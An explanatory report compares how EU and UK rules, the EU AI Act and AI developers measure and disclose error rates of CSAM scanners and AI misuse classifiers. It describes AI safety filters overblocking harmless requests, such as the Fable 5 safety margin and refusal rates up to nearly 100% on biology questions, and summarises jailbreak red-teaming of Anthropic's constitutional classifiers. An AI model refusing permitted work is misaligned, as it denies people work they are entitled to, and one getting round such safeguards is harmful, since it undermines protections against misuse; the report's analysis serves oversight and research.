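The new regulation keeps the old approach to accuracy. It requires scanning tools to limit their error rate "to the maximum extent possible" but sets no numerical limit. A person must confirm suspected grooming and previously unknown material before the provider reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation, but matches with known CSAM do not need this check. Providers must also publish a yearly report that includes "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" for each technology.

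### The error rate in the EU's reporting form

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) contains the standard form for these reports. For known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming separately, a provider enters three numbers:

- A, the number of items that its tools flagged automatically
- B, the number of flagged items that human reviewers found to be wrong
- C, the number of flagged items that people reviewed

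The form defines the error rate as B/A. If people review every flagged item, B/A is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. It does not measure the false positive rate or how much abuse material the tool missed.

If people review only some of the flags, B/A counts every unreviewed flag as correct, so it is not even the false discovery rate. Suppose a tool flags 10,000 images and 5% of the flags are wrong. The table shows what the provider would report if it reviewed random samples of different sizes.

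| Flagged (A) | Reviewed (C) | Found wrong (B) | Error rate on the form (B/A) | Share of reviewed flags found wrong (B/C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | unknown |

The fewer flags a provider reviews, the lower its error rate looks. Readers can correct for this using C, which the form includes, but only if the reviewed flags were a random sample, and providers do not have to state how they chose them. If a provider reviews 1,000 of 10,000 flags and finds 50 mistakes, the true number of wrong flags could be anywhere from 50 to 9,050, because nobody checked the other 9,000. The form's 0.5% error rate corresponds to the lower end of that range.

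This problem probably matters most for known CSAM, where the law lets providers report matches without human confirmation. For new CSAM and grooming, a provider must review a flag before reporting it. It could still leave some flags unreviewed and unreported, and these would also count as correct.

The definitions also differ between categories. The form's general definition of an error covers only content that is not abuse at all, but the row for known CSAM counts a new CSAM image as an error if a tool wrongly matched it to a known one. For grooming, providers count user accounts instead of pieces of content, including the accounts of children who may have been approached. Error rates for grooming therefore cannot be compared with error rates for images.

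### What readers can and cannot work out from the form

The form has no row for the FPR, but readers can roughly estimate it for images. Providers must state how many images, videos and other files they processed, and nearly all of these will be harmless. If the provider in the example scanned 100 million images, its 500 wrong flags would give an FPR of about 0.0005%. This assumes that the flags and the volumes cover the same users, and that every image went through the same tool. Readers can't make this estimate for grooming, because providers report text volume in bytes but count flags by account.

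The form doesn't include the data needed to estimate recall. A provider that raises its threshold will usually get a lower error rate and miss more abuse, but its report will show only the lower error rate. The number of cases identified may fall, but it would also fall if users shared less CSAM.

The error rate also depends on how common CSAM is on each service, so a lower rate does not show that one provider's tool is better than another's. A classifier with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 0.01% would have an error rate of about 11% where one image in 1,000 is CSAM, and about 93% where one in 100,000 is.

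The Commission had a chance to fix some of this in 2026, when the July regulation required it to set a new form within three months of the regulation's entry into force. The Commission may divide the listed categories into subcategories, and "ratios of errors (false positives)" seems broad enough to include the false positive rate. Whether it could add recall is much less clear, because none of the categories covers abuse that the tools failed to find. Legislators would probably have to add recall.

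Providers' reports are also supposed to help the Commission judge whether scanning is proportionate. Its first implementation report, in December 2023, concluded that the available data were insufficient for a definitive answer, though it saw no indication that the exemption was disproportionate. The uniform form followed a year later but does not seem to have settled the question. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the privacy news site anoni.net, quotes a representative of the German civil-liberties group Digitale Gesellschaft, who pointed out that the Commission's assessment still gives no clear answer on proportionality. The next assessment is due 18 months after the new regulation took effect, only a few months before the regulation expires.

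### Claims about classifiers in the 2022 impact assessment

The Commission relied on more specific figures when it proposed a permanent law in May 2022. Its impact assessment cited tests of an image classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation that develops detection software. With the threshold set for a precision of 99.9%, the classifier found 80% of the CSAM in the test set. The assessment also cited Microsoft's figure of 88% "accuracy" for its grooming detection tool, which the Commission took to mean that reviewers would dismiss 12 of every 100 flagged conversations. That makes 88% a measure of precision, and the assessment gave no recall figure with it.

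Thorn's claim is the better of the two because it gives both precision and recall at one threshold, but readers still need the share of CSAM in the test set to calculate the FPR. The table below applies the precision formula to three possible shares, and then to a service where one image in 100,000 is CSAM.

| CSAM in the test set | Implied FPR | Precision on the service |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08% | 1% |
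| 10% | 0.009% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.00008% | 91% |

All three rows are consistent with 99.9% precision and 80% recall. In the first row, 99 of every 100 flags on the service would be wrong, and in the last, nine of every 100 would be. A legislator who took the claim to mean that only one flag in a thousand would be wrong could be badly mistaken, and so could a critic who assumed the worst case.

In their July 2022 joint opinion on the proposal, the EU's data-protection authorities similarly objected that the performance figures came with very little information about the test conditions, and warned that real-world performance could be significantly lower. Stating the false positive rate would have answered only part of this objection, because that rate also depends on the test images, for example on how many are holiday photographs of children on a beach.

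### Ofcom's power to require a scanning tool

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to issue a Technology Notice, which requires a service to use a particular tool to find illegal content. The power covers both public and private communications for child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), but only public content for terrorism. For CSEA, Ofcom can instead order a provider to make its best efforts to develop or obtain a tool.

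Ofcom can require a provider to use a tool only if the tool is accredited, meaning that Ofcom or a body it appoints has found that it meets minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* explains that Ofcom must also commission a report from an independent expert, warn the provider and consider its response, and conclude that the requirement is necessary and proportionate. It must weigh the effects on privacy and free expression, and any less intrusive alternatives.

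Ofcom had still not used the power when it reported to Parliament in February 2026. It could not issue notices because the government had not yet approved any minimum standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. Ofcom sent its advice and draft standards to the government in May, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Publishing the standards does not accredit any tool. Ofcom has to set up an accreditation scheme once the standards are in place, and the *Technology accreditation feasibility study report*, which it commissioned from the consultancy PUBLIC, describes that scheme.

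### How the draft standards score a tool

The May draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) defines the FPR correctly and names it as a measure that every developer must use to evaluate its tool. The draft does not mention precision or recall, but Ofcom's list of illustrative audit questions includes them, along with ROC curves and tables of right and wrong decisions, as evidence a developer might submit.

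All the numbers in the draft are marks for evidence. An assessor gives each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. The points for each objective are converted to a score out of 100. A tool needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics and at least 40 for each of the other objectives. It also needs at least 60 overall and for each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

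A score of 80 therefore does not mean that a tool detects 80% of CSAM. A tool with a thoroughly documented FPR of 1% could outscore one with a poorly documented FPR of 0.001%. In a billion harmless messages, the first would wrongly flag ten million and the second ten thousand. The assessor has some room to object, because the results must show that the tool can detect the content and must have been used to decide that the tool suits its intended environment. But the draft leaves the assessor to decide what FPR is too high.

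The marking scheme could also let a developer reach the required score with weak evidence of overall performance. Ofcom's illustrative list has five questions on performance metrics. If the real audit used the same five, a developer would need 20 of the 25 available points, and could get 21 with four full-mark answers and one weak one. The weak answer could be to the main question on overall performance, where a false positive rate measured on limited or non-diverse data can earn one point. Ofcom could prevent this by adding questions or by making a good answer to the main one compulsory.

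For full marks on that question, a developer needs independently verified results from large, diverse and representative tests, with false positives broken down by content type, language and scenario where relevant. These breakdowns would address much of the objection to a single average FPR. Another question covers how the developer sets confidence thresholds and trades precision against recall for different types of content. This comes closer to requiring an operating point than anything in the EU form.

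However, the draft does not tie accreditation to a threshold. A developer could show a false positive rate of 0.01% at a strict setting, obtain accreditation, and sell the tool to services that run it at a looser one. Ofcom seems to rely on catching this before it issues a notice, when it would again consider evidence on the tool's false positive rate and might commission tests of whether the tool suits the particular service.

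### Why Ofcom did not require a common test

A floor such as "at least 80% recall at a false positive rate of 0.01%" only makes sense if every tool is tested on comparable data. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation*, from December 2024, considered independent performance testing as a possible second stage after the audit. Ofcom or another body would have tested tools of the same type on the same dataset. Ofcom proposed to calculate benchmarked thresholds for a list of metrics, which could have produced numerical floors.

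Ofcom left this stage out of its final advice. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), it cited legal, technical and cost concerns. The National Crime Agency, Britain's police body for serious and organised crime, favoured testing tools on the same data, including real CSAM, but asked who could legally supply and store that data.

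The agency also wanted test sets to have an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal content. Ofcom replied that developers need not use particular datasets or ratios, because it would have no straightforward way to know whether they had run such tests honestly. A developer could, for example, preprocess the data to improve the results. This is a good argument for having someone else run the tests, but a weak one for letting developers choose their own data, since they can cheat at least as easily when choosing it.

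At Google's suggestion, Ofcom also agreed to accept figures that platforms publish under the DSA as evidence. Platforms appear to have measured recall quite differently in those reports, so an assessor would need to know what was in each test set before giving the figures much weight.

### Ofcom's criteria for proactive technology

Accreditation applies to individual products, but most British services will encounter Ofcom's views on accuracy through its codes of practice, which can recommend a kind of technology. The codes on illegal content already recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect known CSAM and configure it to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, but they set no minimum for either.

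In June 2025 Ofcom proposed recommending proactive technology for other illegal content, including previously unknown CSAM, where suitable tools exist. The proposal included criteria for judging whether a tool was accurate, effective and free of bias. It again let providers choose the balance between precision and recall, without setting a numerical minimum.

Letting providers choose the balance has some merit, because hash matching and grooming detection make different kinds of mistakes, and a service that reviews every flag can tolerate more wrong ones than a service that blocks accounts automatically. But in choosing a balance the provider also chooses an operating point, and the duty to strike the right balance does not require it to disclose that point to the public. Ofcom might be able to ask for it in the transparency reports that certain designated services must publish from 2027.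 A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* lists these reports among the regulator's plans.

### Reporting errors afterwards or judging a tool beforehand

The EU and British approaches measure different things, partly because they apply at different times.

| | EU reporting form | Ofcom's May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After a year of scanning | Before Ofcom can require a tool |
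| Data | Flags on the provider's own service | Tests chosen by the developer |
| Precision | Yes, if people review all flags | Possible evidence |
| Recall | No | Possible evidence |
| FPR | No, though sometimes possible to estimate | Mandatory |
| Numerical floor | None | None for error rates, only for audit scores |
| Publication of results | Required | Not required by the draft |

The EU figures have the advantage of describing real users and real mistakes. They can also reveal sudden changes, such as a jump in wrong flags caused by a faulty entry in a hash database. But a provider finds missed abuse only if it checks messages that the tool did not flag. On a private messaging service, people would have to read a random sample of mostly innocent conversations, which is hard to defend on privacy grounds.

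Recall is much easier to measure in a test before deployment than in private messages, because the tester already knows which items are CSAM. However, offenders and ordinary users may behave differently from the people in the test set. The British approach therefore seems better suited to measuring recall, and the EU approach to measuring the precision of flags in use. A false positive rate from tests would be more credible if the provider later published how many items it scanned and how many it wrongly flagged.

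EU law includes one check in advance. Providers must carry out a data-protection impact assessment and consult the supervisory authority before they rely on the exemption, with a short grace period for some tools already in use. The authority could ask for recall and the false positive rate at that point, but the regulation does not require it to.

### How much error the two sides would accept

Privacy and child-protection groups mostly disagree about whom to scan and for what, rather than about a particular error rate. Two British civil-liberties groups, Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, told Ofcom that accreditation should include a human rights impact assessment. The Open Rights Group also wanted assessors to consider risks that the tools create, such as weaker encryption. On this view, even a very accurate scanner may be unacceptable. Ofcom replied that it would consider these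 risks when deciding whether to issue a notice, once it knew which service was involved.

Child-protection groups were more worried that a demanding accreditation process would discourage useful tools. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, was concerned about the cost to developers, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, was among those concerned about complexity and burden. Both suggested making accreditation a publicly recognised mark of quality. In the EU debate, the IWF has said that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. A coalition quoted by Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming.

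*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* summarises a German diplomatic cable from November 2026, which says the European Parliament wants searches to target specific users and cover only known CSAM. At least nine governments want providers to be able to search for new material and grooming too. A better accuracy figure would help to show the drawbacks of each position, but the two would still be hard to reconcile. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the scanning, welcomed the failure to reach a deal in September. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

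Targeting would greatly increase precision, even with the same tool. If the classifier with 80% recall and an FPR of 0.01% scanned everyone's images and one in 100,000 was CSAM, about 7% of its flags would be correct. If it scanned only suspects' images and one in 100 was CSAM, about 99% would be. But it would then find nothing from offenders whom nobody yet suspects, and its 80% recall would apply only to the images it scanned. Limiting searches to known CSAM has a similar drawback, since hash matching cannot find a new image of a child who is still being abused.

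## What the EU AI Act asks providers to say about accuracy and safeguards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI products in general, but two sets of its duties matter for safety filters. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some medical devices and software that marks exams, will have to declare how accurate their systems are. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already have to report to the European Commission on their safeguards, which usually include filters. Neither set of duties explicitly requires providers to state recall, a false-positive rate (FPR) or a threshold, though the duties for high-risk systems come closer.

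### Which filters count as high-risk

Only high-risk AI systems have a direct legal duty to be accurate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. The system's use may appear on a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. Or the system may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under existing EU safety law.

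Most safety filters fit neither description. Annex III does not list moderating social media posts or screening chatbot requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. If a company uses a general-purpose model to build a high-risk product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, the accuracy duty concerns how well the tool ranks them. The model developer's filter matters only if it interferes with the ranking, for instance by blocking a virologist's CV.

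There are exceptions. Annex III includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, and systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during exams, which work much like safety filters. A filter that stops a talking toy from giving a child dangerous advice could also count as high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the toy.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because legislators postponed them in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts a copy of the Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

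### What providers of high-risk systems must declare

The main duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. According to its *Article 13* page, the instructions must also give the level of accuracy that the provider tested and customers can expect, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. When appropriate, they must cover the system's performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the test data.

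"Accuracy" in these articles means a system's ability to perform its intended task, not the share of items it classifies correctly. The Commission explained this meaning when it asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call accuracy an umbrella concept. The provider chooses the metric and must justify the choice in its technical documentation, which must include "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics", according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page.

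A declared metric can omit almost everything a customer needs to know. Suppose 10,000 students sit an exam, 100 of them cheat, and two providers each declare that their monitoring system is 97% accurate.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught, of 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Honest students flagged, of 9,900 | 300 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Recall | 100% | 0% |
| FPR | 3.0% | 2.0% |

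System B is useless, but both declarations are true and name a metric. An authority could object, probably rightly, that accuracy is a poor metric when cheating is rare. But it would have to win that argument case by case, because the Act does not rule out any metric.

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation available to authorities must describe the "main classification choices", what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of its parameters, and decisions about trade-offs. A threshold seems to be one such parameter. However, the provider does not have to give this documentation to customers.

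Customers may have a better argument under Article 13. An adjustable threshold is a foreseeable circumstance that affects expected performance, and so is customer traffic in which harmful items are much rarer than in the provider's tests. On this reading, the instructions should explain how changing the threshold affects both kinds of error, which is close to requiring providers to state several operating points. This is only a plausible reading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no guidelines or case law on what level of accuracy is appropriate, let alone on thresholds.

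Their own main example is an app that, according to press coverage, detects melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". In the general population, a system that never reported melanoma could score about as well. The headline they cite describes the figure as accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean the share of all-clear results that are correct. It is also easy to score well on that measure. If 2 in 1,000 moles are melanomas, 99.8% of all-clears given at random would be correct.

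Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that the EU cannot prescribe metrics or uniform minimum performance levels, because high-risk systems are too varied and the choice of which errors to tolerate is partly moral. This reasoning is convincing for a law that covers both melanoma detectors and exam monitoring, but less so for safety filters alone, which nearly all make the same two kinds of error. It also counts more against fixed minimums than against disclosure, and the researchers favour reporting metrics separately over combining them into one score. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a report by a Brussels think tank, agrees that general criteria are hard to derive, but recommends defining the main categories of information that providers should supply.

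### Duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The second set of duties applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, this threshold is under review.

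Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the main requirements, which contain nothing specific about filters. Providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", test them against deliberate attacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Providers can follow it to comply with the Act or show compliance another way. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk, and Meta declined to sign the code. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed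 that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations.

The chapter formally concerns models, but it also covers the many filters that are separate programs. Measure 5.1 lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as an example of a safety mitigation. Mitigations must be appropriate for the risk and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

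Providers must also test whether their mitigations work. Under Appendix 3.3, the tests must be more thorough the more a provider relies on a mitigation to argue that its model is safe enough to release. Providers must consider "the extent to which their mitigations work as planned", whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

None of the measures mentions recall, false positives or the threshold of a filter. The chapter requires "systemic risk tiers", but these are levels of model capability that trigger stronger safeguards. A provider that tests a filter against jailbreaks will often measure something close to recall, such as the share of attacks the filter stopped. The chapter gives it much less reason to test the filter on harmless requests. If a filter blocked every question about biology, the provider could truthfully report that it was very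 effective against biological misuse.

The chapter acknowledges overblocking only in its introductory recitals. One recital gives "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" as an example of advancing the state of the art. This encourages providers to build more precise safeguards but does not require them to measure their precision.

This omission is defensible, because the chapter is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and a chatbot that refuses harmless questions causes neither. Providers also lose customers when they block too much, which gives them a reason to keep the FPR low. But this commercial pressure is also why a regulator might want the figure. A provider could test its filter at a strict setting, find that it annoys too many customers, and run it at a looser one. Recall can fall steeply between two such settings, as it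 did for the Apple safety filter, so a regulator that saw only the test result could badly overestimate the protection.

The chapter offers some protection against this. Providers must describe the versions of the model they make available, including how their safeguards differ. They must also update their report if a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A large fall in recall would probably count, but the provider makes that judgement first.

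### What goes into the Model Report

Before releasing a model, a provider must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe all safety mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. The provider must also compare the model's systemic risks with safeguards in place to its systemic risks at full capability. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the provider ran and scored the tests.

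These requirements are more demanding than the EU's template for platform moderation, which largely lets platforms choose their own test set. The chapter requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, and its glossary mentions large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and agreement between human labellers as ways to show rigour. If a provider includes a recall figure, the AI Office should therefore be able to find out which attacks the provider used and how many. But the office may not learn how the filter treated ordinary requests, because the provider can argue that this isn't relevant to systemic risk.

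The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help the AI Office understand a test but are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even if a filter handled all five correctly, its true error rate on that test could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

### Who sees the information

The two sets of duties differ most in who receives the information.

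| Document | Regulators | Business customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (high-risk systems) | Yes | Yes | For many systems, through an EU database |
| Technical documentation (high-risk systems) | On request | No | No |
| Model Report (models with systemic risk) | Yes | No right to see it | Summary, if necessary |
| General model documentation (most general-purpose models) | On request | Relevant parts, on request | Voluntary |

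As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of many Annex III systems to upload their instructions for use to a public database, but it exempts areas such as policing and migration. An operating point stated in the instructions could therefore become public as a side effect.

For general-purpose models, the public gets much less information. Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the mitigations and the risk assessment results at a high level, but providers can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A provider might argue that publishing a threshold would weaken its safeguards, because attackers could use it to tune their requests. This is more plausible for the exact score at which a filter acts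 than for its recall and FPR, which are little help to an attacker trying to get through. Some developers publish such rates voluntarily.

Companies that build products on these models have a separate right to documentation. Signatories must provide it within 14 days of a request unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The standard form covers topics such as licensing, intended uses, technical specifications and training data, but has no category for safety filter performance. The Act requires providers to help customers understand a model's limitations, and a customer could argue that overblocking is one of them.

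These companies probably need the FPR most, but an average over all traffic would not be enough for them. If a filter blocks only 0.1% of harmless requests, but all the blocked ones are among the 1% that concern biology, it blocks 10% of harmless biology requests. A company that makes laboratory software would want to know this before choosing a model.

The Commission can request more information than the chapter lists. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their mitigations and evaluations for at least ten years, and record the key decisions in their risk management, so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, gain access to models, order recalls, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could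 therefore probably obtain a filter's operating point from any provider with systemic-risk duties, and the AI Office could inspect the evidence behind it. But the Commission would have to know to ask for the operating point, and the answer would normally stay confidential.

### Technical standards that mention operating points

A requirement to state the operating point could also come from technical standards. If a provider of a high-risk system follows a European standard that the Commission has adopted for the Act, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding legal duty. Under Article 55, the same applies to providers of general-purpose models where a standard covers their obligations. Following a standard is voluntary, but the presumption gives providers a strong incentive to do so.

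The European standard on accuracy is still at an early stage. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework series to cover accuracy and robustness. Part 2 now covers transparency, and accuracy has moved to part 4, prEN 18229-4. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, but it names no metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave the difficult choices to providers.

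The Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking methods must be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the Act sets no error rate for the tools that detect the marks.

ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification published in 2022, goes further. It describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, and India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Its final clause lists what evaluators should report, including the number of true and false positives "at representative operating points". The full item is confusingly worded, since it refers to true and false positives "correctly and incorrectly classified", but the intention seems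 clear.

The same clause recommends reporting the size and composition of the test data. Together, these items are enough to calculate an operating point. An annex shows the method for an example classifier, where lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raises recall from 68% to 96% and the false positive rate from 2% to 14%.

The specification also contains advice that would have improved several of the claims discussed so far. Evaluators should not use accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and they must test all the models in a comparison on the same data. The specification also warns against using the AUROC on unbalanced data, whereas *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends it for that situation. Because the AUROC ignores prevalence, it helps researchers compare classifiers across datasets but doesn't show operators how many flags will be wrong.

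However, the reporting list is a recommendation, because the clause uses "should", which marks advice in ISO documents, while "shall" marks a requirement. The specification also doesn't define "representative", so a provider could report two or three flattering thresholds and leave out the one it uses. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to follow the specification. Annex IV only requires providers that don't apply European harmonised standards to list the other relevant standards they have used.

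ISO has marked the specification for revision, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the replacement will also cover other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems. The revision and the new European standard are both opportunities to make the advice a requirement and to specify that the operating points must include the one in use.

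## What AI developers publish about their misuse classifiers

AI developers run safety filters on requests to their own models, mainly to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They usually call these filters misuse classifiers and describe them in launch announcements and in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These documents contain plenty of figures, but many are not error rates. The error rates they do include often cover only one of the two kinds of error, either harmful requests missed or harmless requests flagged.

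### What prompts developers to publish

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. They also promised to be open about how they implement their frameworks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commitments do not require companies to report recall, a false-positive rate (FPR) or any other measure of how well a filter works.

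Company frameworks tend to define levels of model capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, describes two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model can give human attackers meaningful technical help, and a Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself. The tiers determine which safeguards Anthropic needs before a broad release, but they do not set the share of attacks a classifier has to catch.

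California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, made part of this compulsory. It requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. The Act does not require error rates either, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that advertised a 99% block rate measured on trivially easy attacks might conceivably break this rule, while one that published no figure would not.

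### Anthropic's research classifiers

Anthropic's research papers come closer to stating an operating point than most of its product announcements do. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues trained filters on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In about 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, no one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

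The researchers then built a more lenient version and measured both kinds of error. Of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and refused roughly one extra conversation in 260. These figures are nearly an operating point. Their main weakness is that the researchers generated the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can change approach after each refusal. In January 2026 a follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

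### The wider safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much stricter filters. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 adds a classifier for requests that could speed up frontier AI development.

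When one of these classifiers fires in the Claude apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default but can turn the fallback on. A false positive can therefore break a developer's product while barely affecting an app user.

The "safety margin" is the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This choice moved the classifiers along the ROC curve towards higher recall and a higher false positive rate. Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model quickly. Google DeepMind's researchers gave more weight to a low false positive rate when they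 chose a threshold for their Gemini probe.

Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram of the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, but gave no recall or false positive rate for the boundary before or after the change. To interpret those figures, readers would also need to know which blocks count as mistakes. In July, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity requests and how the classifiers should treat each one.

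| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding | Allow |

The third category, low-risk dual-use requests, makes any FPR ambiguous. Suppose the classifiers block 20 of 1,000 benign requests and 40 of 100 low-risk dual-use requests. The FPR is 2% if only benign requests count as harmless, and 5.5% if low-risk requests count too. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, would probably want to count much of the second category as harmless too.

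### Fallback in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a flag rate, the share of all sessions in which at least one classifier fired, rightly or wrongly. The figure comes from what the company called early data, and because it was published on launch day, it presumably describes testers and early customers rather than the general public.

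Few users are planning a cyberattack, so most of the flagged sessions were probably harmless or borderline. The 5% figure is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the false positive rate per session, but the rate per request could be far lower. If each session contained 20 requests and the classifiers flagged each request independently, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. In practice, flags probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about viruses often asks another.

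The figure also contains no information about recall. A classifier that fired at random in 4% of sessions would meet the same description.

Outside evaluators reported much higher rates in the days after launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected several of them.

| Evaluator or test | Material | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
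| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On its overall index, the two scores differed by 0.22 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. This lowers the score only on questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have stopped at least about 38% of the questions.

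### How 5% and 36% can both be true

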